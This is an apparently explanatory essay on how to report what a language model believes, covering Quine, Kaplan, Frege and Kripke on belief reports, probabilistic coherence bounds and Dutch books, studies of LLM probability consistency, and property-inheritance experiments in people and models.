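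An evaluator might truly report of one species that a model believes it to have land-living ancestors and also believes it to have none. If the model answered about the species under two names and didn't connect them, these reports don't show that the model contradicted itself.

### When a name may move out of a report

Quine also held that we may in general move a name or description out of a de dicto report, a step called exportation. For example, we may go from "Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy" to "Of the man in the brown hat, Ralph believes that he is a spy."

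David Kaplan showed in *Quantifying In* (1969) that this step, exportation, can go wrong. Ralph believes that there are spies and that they all differ in height, so he believes that the shortest spy is a spy. If there is a shortest spy, exportation implies that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. As Kaplan points out, the FBI would be interested in a man who suspects a particular person, but not in Ralph's belief that no two spies are the same height. *Quantifiers and propositional attitudes* (2008), a later defence of Quine, argues that critics confuse Quine's distinction between notional and relational belief with his distinction between two-place and three-place belief, and that exportation doesn't undermine his account.

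Kaplan's own remedy is to restrict exportation to names that represent the object to the believer. He uses "name" broadly, so that it includes descriptions. A name α represents x to Ralph if and only if

- α denotes x,
- α is a name of x for Ralph, and
- α is sufficiently vivid.

A name denotes whatever fits it, but it is a name of x for Ralph only if x also played a suitable part in the events that led him to use it. Kaplan compares this to photography, where a picture of one twin may look just like the other without being a picture of him. The shortest spy fits Ralph's description but had no part in how Ralph came to use it, so we can't infer from Ralph's belief that the shortest spy is a spy that he believes this of that particular man.

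A vivid name brings enough detail to Ralph's mind that, if it fits a real person and comes from that person, we would say Ralph knows him. Kaplan uses Sherlock Holmes to explain why the name must be vivid. Holmes has just examined a murder victim. The description "the murderer" fits the killer, who also caused the evidence that led Holmes to use it. But Holmes has no suspect yet, so it would be wrong to say that there is someone he believes to be the murderer.

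By these standards, "the youngest whale alive" doesn't give a model a belief about a particular whale, just as "the shortest spy" doesn't give Ralph a belief about a particular spy. The model may agree that the youngest whale alive has land-living ancestors and still have no belief about the calf off Tasmania. A famous name comes closer to meeting the standards. Kaplan would still count a picture as one of Julius Caesar after a photocopier, a television broadcast and a monk had each copied it badly. A model learns the name "George Eliot" from texts that go back, through many copies, to people who knew her, so the name could be a name of her for the model. It is harder to decide whether the name is vivid enough, since Kaplan allows that vividness comes in degrees and depends partly on our interests.

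A de re report may be true even when we aren't entitled to infer it. Cohen (2008) imagines that Ralph suspects a man he saw on the 72 bus of being a spy. The man happens to be the shortest spy, so Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy, but we would have to ask Ralph about the man on the bus to learn this.

### The converse Barcan principle

If a believer thinks that everything has some property H, a principle of modal logic would let us infer that she has a belief about each thing:

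From B(∀x Hx), infer ∀x B(Hx)

Logicians call it the converse Barcan principle, because it reverses one that Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed. (The teacher with the imaginary fourth pupil is a counterexample to Barcan Marcus's own principle when we apply it to belief.)

In the possible-worlds theory of belief, the premise means that in every world that the believer leaves open, everything in that world has H. Take any actual thing, x. She believes that x has H only if x has H in all those worlds, and the premise guarantees this only for worlds that contain x. The principle therefore holds if every world v that she leaves open contains everything in the actual world w:

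D(w) ⊆ D(v)

where D(w) is the domain of w, the set of things that "everything" covers there. Suppose Nora believes that everyone in her house is asleep, but she doesn't know that a lodger called Max moved into the attic today. Max belongs to the actual domain, the people in the house, but he is missing from worlds that Nora leaves open. She has no belief that he is asleep.

The principle also assumes that names work like the x in B(Hx), which refers to the same thing in every world. A name can replace x only if it picks out the same thing in every world the believer leaves open. "The shortest spy" picks out different people in different worlds. Ralph's two descriptions of Ortcutt pick out two different men in each world he leaves open, so they can't both pick out Ortcutt. The principle relies on closure too, since going from a claim about everything to a claim about one thing is an inference.

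Even with all these assumptions, the evaluator's colleague can't derive his sentence. When we apply the principle to the claim about whales, we get only

∀x B(Fx → Gx)

The model believes of each thing that if it is a whale, then it has land-living ancestors. To reach ∀x (Fx → B(Gx)), the colleague must also assume that the model recognises every whale as a whale:

∀x (Fx → B(Fx))

This assumption applies the membership premise to every whale, so the model must believe of each whale that it is a whale. That is false for the unseen calf, and also for every orca if the model thinks orcas are dolphins and not whales.

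### One novelist under two names

Mary Ann Evans published her novels under the name George Eliot. Suppose a model says in one conversation that every novel by George Eliot is out of copyright. In another, a user asks whether she may reprint the first novel by Mary Ann Evans. The model takes Evans for a living writer and answers that the book is still in copyright. With e for George Eliot, m for Mary Ann Evans, n for the novel, W(x, y) for "x is a novel by y" and P for "is out of copyright", the model has accepted

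∀x (W(x, e) → Px), W(n, m) and ¬Pn

These claims are consistent until we add e = m, which is true but is not one of the model's claims. To derive a contradiction from the model's beliefs, we have to infer "The model believes that n is by George Eliot" from "The model believes that n is by Mary Ann Evans". Philosophers disagree about whether this inference is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* compares their views using Lois Lane, who thinks that Superman is strong and Clark Kent isn't.

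Naive Russellians hold that a name contributes only its bearer to a belief. The two reports about the novel then attribute the same belief, so the model does believe that n is by George Eliot, and its beliefs can't all be true. But the model need not be irrational, because it can believe the same claim in two ways, such as under the name "George Eliot" and under the name "Mary Ann Evans", and only someone who believes a claim and its denial in the same way is irrational. Many Naive Russellians would call the report that mentions George Eliot true but misleading.

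This is a problem because people use reports of belief to predict what others will do. A publisher who heard that the model believes n to be by George Eliot would expect it to answer that n is out of copyright, but it answers that n is in copyright.

Frege held that a name inside a belief report refers to a way of thinking of its bearer. "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" are tied to different ways of thinking of her, so replacing one name with the other can make a true report false. On his view, the model doesn't believe that n is by George Eliot. Its beliefs are consistent, and it is wrong about the copyright because it hasn't recognized that the names refer to the same person. This gives the publisher the right prediction. But Frege's view has difficulty with sentences like "Many people believe that George Eliot was a great novelist", because those people may think of her in different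 ways.

Mark Crimmins and John Perry agree with the Russellians that names contribute only their bearers, but they add that a speaker who reports a belief also tacitly refers to a way of thinking, which depends on the context. If an evaluator says that the model believes n to be by George Eliot, her readers will normally take her to mean that it thinks of the author as George Eliot, and on that reading the report is false. The same sentence could be true if said to a librarian who only wants to know which real person the model credits with the book. Critics object that no word in the sentence refers to a way of thinking, and that without one it is hard to separate what a speaker says from what else she conveys.

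Of these views, Crimmins and Perry's best fits how people talk, but an evaluator doesn't have to choose one. If she reports the claim in the words the model accepted, her report is true on all three views and lets readers predict the model's next answer.

### Kripke's puzzle

Saul Kripke found a similar problem that doesn't depend on replacing one name with another. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a beautiful city and says, "Londres est jolie." He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours. He doesn't realise that this is the city he heard about in France, and he says, "London is not pretty."

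Kripke's argument uses two principles about reporting beliefs. According to the principle of disquotation, someone who understands a sentence and sincerely accepts it after reflection believes what it expresses. According to the principle of translation, a true sentence remains true when translated. We conclude from Pierre's French sentence that he believes London is pretty, and from his English sentence that he believes London is not pretty. Yet Pierre could be an excellent logician, because he can't discover his mistake by thinking harder unless he learns that Londres is London.

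Kripke blames the puzzle on our practice of reporting beliefs. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for attributing either belief to Pierre and some reason to think that he has neither. That is hard to accept, because while Pierre lived in France he surely believed that London was pretty, and nothing has changed his mind about Londres.

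We can separate the believer's mistakes from the reporter's by asking whether the believer accepts that the two names refer to the same thing. If Pierre learned that Londres is London and kept both opinions, he would be contradicting himself. Similarly, an evaluator can ask the model whether George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans. If it answers no, its answers are consistent with each other, and the contradiction arises only when the evaluator substitutes one name for the other. If it answers yes, it has supplied the missing premise e = m, and its answers can't all be true.

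Even when a name is repeated, the believer may think it refers to two different things. In another of Kripke's examples, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and doesn't realise that they are the same man. This does little to excuse the original answers about the orca, because nothing in those questions suggests two kinds of orca.

### What an evaluator may write

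| What the model has said | What the evaluator may write | What she may not yet write |
|---|---|---|
| All whales have ancestors that lived on land | The model believes that all whales have ancestors that lived on land | Of every whale, the model believes that it has such ancestors |
| It has added that the orca is a whale | The model's answers entail that the orca has such ancestors, and it can be held to that | The model believes that the orca has such ancestors |
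| It has then denied that the orca has such ancestors | The model believes that the orca has no such ancestors, and its three answers can't all be true | The model doesn't believe the general claim |

Every belief report in the table assumes that the model has beliefs and answers sincerely. An evaluator who doubts either assumption can write "says" instead of "believes". An evaluator who doubts that models make assertions can still state the entailment without holding the model to it.

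The evaluator should also be careful about reporting "The model does not believe that the orca has such ancestors". To infer this from the model's denial, she needs converse disquotation, the principle that anyone who sincerely and reflectively rejects a sentence they understand doesn't believe what it expresses. Naive Russellians reject this principle because the model might accept the same claim in other words, perhaps about "the killer whale". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the inference to concluding that Sally didn't walk to school because she didn't walk there naked. The evaluator can more safely report that the model denied the claim when she asked it about "the orca".

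### When a model reports a belief

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers, so a model may end up judging what someone believes. To do this well, it has to separate that belief from what is true.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on prompts in which a user states a belief and then asks whether she holds it. If she says she believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, the correct answer is yes, even though the claim is false. The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when the claim was true and 54.4% when it was false. Their accuracy on false claims was higher, at 80.7%, when the believer was a third person such as James.

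In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person test with ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They used the same 500 true and 500 false claims but replaced "believe" with each of 18 expressions, from "suppose" to "am 80% confident". With "believe", accuracy was on average 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain". With "seriously doubt", accuracy was about 14 points lower for true claims than for false ones.

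One would expect the reversal if the models were judging the claim instead of reporting the user's attitude to it. When a user says she seriously doubts a true claim, such a model answers that she doesn't doubt it, because the claim is true. In one example, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B corrected the pope's name and the religion, then answered that the user did not suppose this. A second model classed 42.9% of 9,000 pieces of written reasoning as mainly fact-checking. On false claims, answers with such reasoning were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other answers.

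Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The table shows average accuracy on false claims, in per cent.

| Expression | No instruction | Required | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
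| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

They conclude that the models can report a user's belief but confuse this task with checking the claim. The instructions also reminded the models that the question was about the user's stated belief, and that reminder alone might have helped. But the instruction that allowed fact-checking contained the same reminder and raised accuracy by only 2 to 9 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from forbidding fact-checking.

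The result for "vaguely remember" needs a different interpretation. We don't normally say that someone remembers something that never happened, so "no" may be a reasonable answer when the claim is false. This would also explain why accuracy stayed lowest for this expression when Nguyen and Salim forbade fact-checking.

They also tried to reduce the fact-checking directly, by weakening the link between the claim and the answer inside each model. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, and lowered its accuracy in judging whether those claims were true only from 83% to 80%. None of the other nine models improved by more than about a percentage point, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse.

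The models differed widely on false claims with "believe". Gemma 3 27B was right 97% of the time and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B only 33%, though the Qwen model reached 96% when told not to fact-check. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, which may do better. An evaluator who uses a model as a grader should still check for this error, since a grader with accurate information about whale evolution might not record that another model believes orcas have no land-dwelling ancestors.

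## How confidence in a general claim limits confidence in its instances

Saying that a model believes all whales have ancestors that lived on land does not specify how confident the model is. Two models may both answer yes when asked if the claim is true, though one is 99% sure and the other is 70% sure. Credence measures this confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A believer is coherent if her credences obey the rules of probability, which connect her credence in a general claim with her credence in each instance.

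### The lowest credence an instance can have

A claim can't be more probable than anything it entails. "Everything is made of matter" entails that this teapot is made of matter, so someone who gives the universal claim a credence of 0.9 must give the claim about the teapot at least 0.9. With cr for credence, the rule is

cr(∀x Gx) ≤ cr(Ga)

The claim about whales doesn't entail anything about the orca until we add the membership premise. Let u be the credence in "All whales have ancestors that lived on land", f the credence in "The orca is a whale", and g the credence in "The orca has ancestors that lived on land". The first two claims together entail the third, so g must be at least the probability that both are true. The first is false with probability 1 − u and the second with probability 1 − f. The probability that at least one is false is therefore no more than the sum of these, which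 gives

g ≥ 1 − (1 − u) − (1 − f) = u + f − 1

If a model's credences in the general claim (u) and the membership premise (f) are both 0.9, coherence requires its credence in the instance (g) to be at least 0.8 and allows it to be exactly 0.8. For example, there could be 100 equally likely possibilities. In 80 of them all three claims are true, in 10 the orca is a whale that breaks the general rule, and in the other 10 the rule holds but the orca is neither a whale nor descended from land animals. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.9, this model believes the general claim and the membership premise but not the instance, so closure fails even though the model's credences are coherent.

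The model in the orca exchange went further and denied the instance. At most two of its three answers can be true, so a coherent model's credences in them add up to at most 2 and can't all be above 2/3. A model that is 70% confident of each answer is therefore incoherent. But a model that is 60% confident of each can be coherent and will still answer yes, yes and no if it has to choose. An evaluator who collects only yes-or-no answers can't tell these two models apart.

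When g is below the bound, the gap shows how badly the credences fit together:

shortfall = max(0, u + f − 1 − g)

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the general claim, 0.95 to the membership premise and 0.6 to the instance. The bound is 0.85, so the shortfall is 0.25.

We can also express this as a loss of money. Suppose the model treats its credence in a claim as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. A bookmaker sells the model a bet on the general claim for $0.90 and a bet on the membership premise for $0.95, then buys a bet on the instance from it for $0.60. The model has spent $1.25 more than it received. If all three claims are true, it collects $2 and pays out $1. Otherwise at least one premise is false, so it collects at most $1. Either way, it loses at least 25 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the argument that coherent believers avoid them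 goes back to Ramsey.

The shortfall doesn't show which credence is wrong. The model could remove it by raising the instance to 0.85, lowering the general claim to 0.65 or lowering the membership premise to 0.7. A shortfall of zero doesn't show that the model is well informed either, since a model that answers 0.5 to every question also has none. The bound applies only to universal claims, not to generics such as "Robins lay eggs".

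### From the instances back to the general claim

Suppose a historian's book makes 100 claims, and she gives each a credence of 0.99 and treats them as independent. Her credence that they are all true should be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so she should think it more likely than not that the book contains a mistake.

That calculation depends on the claims being independent. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, but they cannot all lose. The claims about individual whale species support each other, because the evidence that one species descends from land animals is largely evidence that all whales share such an ancestor. A zoologist who is 0.99 confident about each species can reasonably be nearly as confident about all of them together. If each of 100 instances has a credence of 0.99, the rules of probability alone allow any credence in the general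 claim from 0 to 0.99.

The book is the example in the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. If belief is a credence of at least 0.9, the historian believes each claim but not that they are all true. With 230 claims instead of 100, her credence that the book contains a mistake passes 0.9. She then believes every claim and also believes that at least one is false, so her beliefs can't all be true. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, someone believes of each ticket that it will lose and knows that one will win. Both people have coherent credences. The paradoxes arise because it also seems that a rational person's beliefs should be consistent.

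Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* discusses a proposal by Clayton Littlejohn and Julien Dutant that treats the two cases differently. It allows inconsistent beliefs in cases like the preface, where the author is confident that she knows each claim, but not in cases like the lottery, where the ticket holder is confident that she doesn't know, of any ticket, that it will lose. This fits how people talk. Historians assert the dates in their books, but few people would assert that a particular ticket in tomorrow's draw will lose.

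We can try to avoid the preface paradox by treating belief as fragmented. If the historian's beliefs don't form a single system that is available to her all at once, the requirement that a single system be consistent doesn't apply to them taken together. If they do form such a system, she can see every claim and all her evidence at once, so she has no reason to expect a mistake. Nobody would write a preface admitting to mistakes in a book of two sentences, and an author with a perfect memory would be in the same position with a long book.

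But probability explains the two-sentence book better. If a historian is 99% sure of each claim, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2% with two claims and 63% with a hundred. A perfect memory wouldn't change these figures, because a forged letter in an archive would mislead even a historian who remembers everything. She doesn't have to give up any claim in her book, since she is still 99% sure of each. This answers the objection, which a defender of the reply might raise, that worrying about such remote possibilities leads to doubt about everything.

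A model that denies a general claim after affirming every instance the evaluator tested may be reasoning like the historian. For example, it might confirm each of 100 dates in a table of battles, then answer no when asked whether the table is free of errors. If the general claim also covers cases the evaluator didn't ask about, the model has a further reason to expect an exception.

This defence is weaker when the list of instances is short and complete. Suppose a model is certain that there are eight planets and gives 0.99 to each being larger than the Moon. The chance that at least one is not larger is then at most 0.08, so the model must give at least 0.92 to the claim that all the planets are larger than the Moon.

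### Whether models' stated probabilities obey the rules

An evaluator can learn a model's credences by asking for them, which worked well for the most capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested. None of the experiments described here compares a universal claim with one of its instances, but several test the rules that the bounds follow from.

The earliest is now history. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

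P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The models' answers were often incoherent, and the errors resembled people's. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out near zero on average, while sums with more plus terms came out too high. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a judgement mixes samples of evidence with a prior expectation, which pulls it towards the middle of the scale:

average judgement = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

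Here θ is the underlying probability, N is the number of samples, and β is the strength of the prior. For example, with N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.99 becomes 0.892, and one of 0.01 becomes 0.108.

Stating credences closer to 0.5 than the underlying ones can hide a shortfall. Suppose a model's underlying credences are 0.9 for the general claim, 0.9 for the membership premise and 0.7 for the instance. The lower bound for the instance is then 0.8, so the shortfall is 0.1. After the same adjustment, the model would state 0.82, 0.82 and 0.66. The bound for these figures is 0.64, so they show no shortfall.

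In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models' forecasts of real events against ten consistency rules, asking for each forecast separately. Two of the rules together give the bound for the orca. The Consequence rule says that a claim can't be more probable than what it entails, and the And rule says that the probability of "P and Q" must be at least the probability of P plus the probability of Q, minus 1. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the Consequence rule in 27% of tests based on prediction-market questions and 18% of tests based on news articles. It broke the And rule in 24% and 23% of these tests, respectively. A test counted as a failure only if the violation was at least as bad as giving two parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election that only one can win.

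The same model did worse on rules that require exact equality. In more than half of the tests, it broke the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1. This may be partly because an inequality leaves room for small errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because o1-mini also failed 48% of the tests of an inequality rule for "P or Q".

Paleka and colleagues also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency with the other rules.

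Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) studied how models update their beliefs and act on them in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. According to the summary in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that well-calibrated reports of uncertainty did not necessarily lead to consistent actions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the things it calls 80% likely are true. A model that reports incoherent probabilities isn't necessarily misreporting its beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully obey the rules of probability.

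Two studies from October 2026 put related questions to models in separate conversations and got quite different results. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. One of their three tests checked whether a claim ever received a higher probability than something it entails. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. The other two checked whether probabilities added up to 1 and whether two descriptions of the same event received the same probability.

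When the questions came in separate conversations, the violation rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and test. When they came in one conversation, it fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no single view that persists across conversations to apply them to. But the high rates are a poor guide to the size of the errors, because even a mismatch of one percentage point makes a Dutch book possible.

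Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured the size of the errors in seven recent models. In one test, a model reads reports from several sources about whether a textile plant will close. It then states the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a newspaper called the Gazette is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers fit together:

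0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The Gazette is careful with probability 0.258. The chance of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Potash asked for each number separately and compared a model's direct answer about closure with the answer implied by its others. Some questions had three wordings, to separate persistent inconsistencies from those that depended on the phrasing. The table gives both measures in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

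| Model | Average gap | Gap that persisted across wordings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

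The second measure gives more weight to large errors, so it can exceed the first. On the ordinary scale, the average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from unstable answers and would shrink with averaging, while more of Gemini's persisted. In every model, larger gaps were associated with less accurate answers.

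Potash's models had an advantage over Filbry and colleagues' because every prompt contained all the relevant records. Every conversation about the textile plant therefore started from the same evidence, while answers about a future film depended on what the model recalled from training. Questions about whales and orcas are more like the film questions, so their gaps may not be as small as the ones Potash found.

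### Goldstein's argument for a permanent limit

Goldstein argues that larger models and more training will never make a language model fully coherent across separate conversations. He starts from the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens such as "30%", which state a probability. In his example, A and B can't both be true, and the model splits its probability among three estimates of how likely they are.

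| Weight the model gives the view | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each of the three views is coherent. If the program always picks the most probable answer, it will state 30% for A and 40% for B. But two of the views, with a combined weight of 0.6, give 30% for "A or B", so it will state 30% there. It will then have given B a higher probability than "A or B", even though B entails "A or B". A person with the same doubts would average the three views and answer 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is coherent. Goldstein attributes the program's incoherence to the difference between predicting which answer is likely to come next and judging how likely an event is.

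The argument has two premises. The first is that an ideally rational model's token probabilities are consistent with the meanings of sentences, so that "yes" to "Is A true?" is as probable as "no" to "Is A not true?" The second is that the model remains uncertain which probability to state, and this matters more here because a model that was nearly certain of the answers 21%, 25% and 46% would avoid the problem. Goldstein defends the second premise by arguing that training text contains many different claims about likelihood, so a model predicts that text best by spreading its probability over several answers. He adds that training methods penalise extreme predictions.

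This defence fits pre-training better than it fits the models people now use. Goldstein sets later training aside because a model's output still depends on its token probabilities. It does, but later training can change how spread out those probabilities are, and a model that reasons first can calculate an answer instead of guessing what a writer would say. On Potash's simpler questions that supplied every number, the average gap was at most 0.055 in all seven models. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested models by repeating questions on which neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models with extra training on a narrow task typically did so often.

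So the second premise isn't a fixed fact about next-word prediction. Goldstein can still reply that any variation between conversations will sometimes break the rules, and this is enough to rule out *ideal* rationality. But Zhu and Griffiths note that people also give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. An evaluator needs to know how large a model's violations are, and Goldstein's argument doesn't settle that.

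Goldstein considers random sampling worse than always picking the most likely answer, because a model that samples can contradict itself outright. But sampling can also be used to test his explanation. If an evaluator asked the model in his example each question thousands of times and averaged the replies, she would get about 21%, 25% and 46%, the same as the person who averages the three views. The test works for any rule that only adds and subtracts probabilities, including the bound u + f − 1, provided the program samples answers at the probabilities the model assigns. If the averages still show a clear shortfall, a mixture of coherent views can't explain it, and the first premise is false of that model.

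Goldstein accepts that his argument doesn't rule out coherence within a single conversation. Once the conversation contains the answers 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model could be certain that 70% is the right answer for "A or B". Filbry and colleagues' results fit this well. But giving the answers in the same conversation doesn't guarantee coherence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates followed the rules of probability less closely as interactions grew longer.

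## Whether models extend general facts to their instances

A model may have learned that all whales have ancestors that lived on land, and that the orca is a whale, without ever having read about the orca's ancestors. To answer a question about those ancestors correctly, it has to infer that what is true of all whales is true of the orca. Psychologists call this kind of inference property inheritance. People don't make it as consistently as logic requires, so it would be unfair to judge models without looking at people first.

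### People and unusual members

The psychologist Steven Sloman reported in 1998 that how readily people extend a property from a category to a member depends on how typical the member is. His participants extended an unfamiliar property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds (described in Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024, *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*). Sloman concluded that people may judge only how similar the member is to the category, without consulting a stored classification.

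"Birds" could be a generic, which tolerates exceptions, but the effect also appears with "all". *The inverse conjunction fallacy* (Jönsson and Hampton, 2006) gives one of Sloman's examples. If all animals use norepinephrine as a neurotransmitter, it follows that all mammals and all reptiles do, but people found the argument about mammals stronger.

A rating of how strong an argument seems is still some way from a denial. Jönsson and Hampton therefore asked people what they believed about familiar things. One pair of sentences was "All sofas have backrests" and "All uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests". With P for being a sofa, Q for being uncomfortable and handmade, and R for having a backrest, the second follows from the first:

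∀x (Px → Rx), therefore ∀x ((Px ∧ Qx) → Rx)

There is no separate membership premise to dispute here, because the narrower sentence already describes its subjects as sofas.

In the first experiment, 21 students in London judged 28 such sentences, half with the extra adjectives and half without. No student saw both versions of a sentence. The students accepted 72% of the general claims and 51% of the narrower ones. They were also more confident about the general claims they accepted than about the narrower ones they accepted (7.8 versus 6.3 on a ten-point scale).

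The second experiment gave both versions to the same people, on average 18 sentences apart. Its 21 participants produced 278 usable pairs of answers.

| | Accepts the narrower claim | Rejects the narrower claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the general claim | 154 (55%) | 56 (20%) |
| Rejects the general claim | 21 (8%) | 47 (17%) |

The 56 pairs in the top right are contradictions. Some must be slips of attention, and the 21 pairs in the bottom left give a rough idea of how many. Subtracting those 21 leaves 35 pairs, or about 13% of the total. This probably removes too many, because rejecting the general claim and accepting the narrower one is consistent, so not all 21 were slips. Among the 154 pairs where participants accepted both claims, they were more confident of the general claim in 97 and of the narrower one in only 25. Those 97 pairs break the rule that a claim can't be more probable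 than something it entails.

Jönsson and Hampton named the error after the conjunction fallacy of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose participants thought that a dull man called Bill was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. Some philosophers think people commit that older fallacy because they judge how well the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. Jönsson and Assarsson argue that such explanations can't account for the inverse version.

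The participants might have doubted that uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas, much as a model might doubt that the orca is a whale. Jönsson and Hampton showed sentences of this kind to another 21 students, who agreed with them 90% of the time. Leaving out the six most doubtful items barely changed the earlier results. To test whether people take "all" loosely, Jönsson and Hampton gave 69 students the sentences with "all", "all … always", "every single" or "100%". Acceptance was 15 percentage points lower for the narrower claims than for the general ones with "all" and "every single", and 10 points lower with the other two wordings. The experiment was too small to show whether that difference between wordings was real, but no wording removed the error.

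Jönsson and Hampton's explanation is that people judge how strongly a property belongs to a description. A backrest is an important feature of sofas but not of uncomfortable handmade things, so it counts for less in "uncomfortable handmade sofas". If that is right, people hardly consider that uncomfortable handmade sofas are a subset of sofas, and saying "all sofas" instead of "sofas" makes little difference.

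The order of the questions made no significant difference either. The contradictory answers appeared in 23% of pairs when the narrower claim came first and 17% when it came second. Order mattered much more in Sommer and Lombrozo's study of whales and hair, perhaps because the related questions came close together. Jönsson and Hampton's participants saw the second version many sentences later and may not have connected it with the first.

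Jönsson and Hampton deliberately chose unusual subsets, so the 20% isn't a general human error rate. It does show that when a model accepts a universal claim but denies it for an unusual subset, it can be making an error that careful human readers also make.

### A property that means nothing

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022), an early test of property inheritance, examined 22 models, including BERT and GPT-2. It introduced a made-up animal ("A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly") and checked whether the models gave "can fly" a higher probability there than after "A wug is a penguin". They often seemed to get this right. The paper then added a sentence about a second made-up animal, such as "A dax is a penguin", and tested whether the models could tell which of the two can fly. Many did much worse, and some of the larger ones scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

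In *BeliefBank* (2021), Nora Kassner and colleagues stored a model's answers in an external memory and used a separate program to revise the ones that clashed. This made the combined system more consistent, but some of that consistency came from the separate program.

Rodriguez and colleagues studied four later models, all still small and from before 2025. They asked questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" "Daxable" is a made-up word, so a model can't have memorized the answer. Half of the 4,032 category pairs matched a kind with one of its members, and the other half matched a kind with something outside it. The nonmembers were either very similar to the kind, as bees are to birds, or very dissimilar, as cabinets are.

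For each question, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

A model scored a point if its tendency to say yes was above 0.5 for a member or below 0.5 for an outsider. The average, which Rodriguez and colleagues call taxonomic sensitivity, would be 0.5 for a model that guessed. They also calculated how closely a model's tendency to say yes followed the similarity between the two categories. They measured similarity in two ways, from how people use the words in text and from which of three things, such as a crow, a sparrow and a ship, people picked as the odd one out. Because they chose a separate set of outsiders with each measure, every model has two scores.

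| Model | Sensitivity, word use | Correlation, word use | Sensitivity, human choices | Correlation, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The models mostly applied the property to members of the category and not to outsiders, and they were more likely to answer "yes" when the categories were similar. They preferred "no" in 83 to 98% of cases when the question switched properties halfway ("birds are daxable", "robins have feps"), so they weren't just responding to related nouns.

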